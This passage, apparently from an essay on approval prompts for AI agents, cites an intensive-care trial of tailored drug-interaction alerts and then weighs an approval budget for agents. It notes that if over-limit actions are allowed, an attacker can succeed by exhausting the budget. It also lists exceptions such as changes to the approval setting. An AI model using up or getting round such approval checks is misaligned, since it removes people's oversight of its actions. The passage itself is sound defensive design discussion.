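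A trial of 9,887 intensive care patients gives some evidence from real work that fewer warnings can be better. Intensive care doctors override about 90% of warnings about drug interactions, usually for good reason. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues tested warnings adapted to these units, which switched to them at different times in random order. According to the review *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, showing only the highly relevant warnings reduced the number of high-risk drug combinations given to patients by 12–14%. The trial supports choosing warnings by relevance, but it did not test a limit on how many relevant warnings a doctor could see.

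How the system handles a request that exceeds the limit matters more than the limit itself. If the system allows the action, an attacker can succeed by using up the budget. If it refuses or delays the action, the usual downside is that some legitimate work has to wait. Waiting can also be harmful, for example if an agent needs approval to stop a faulty program that is deleting customer records.

A short list of exceptions would cover such cases. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues did not count confirmations that a company's policy required, such as checking a customer's identity. For a coding agent, the list could include changes to the approval setting and to live systems that customers depend on. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions on those systems themselves. The list has to stay short because every exception adds prompts that the budget does not limit.
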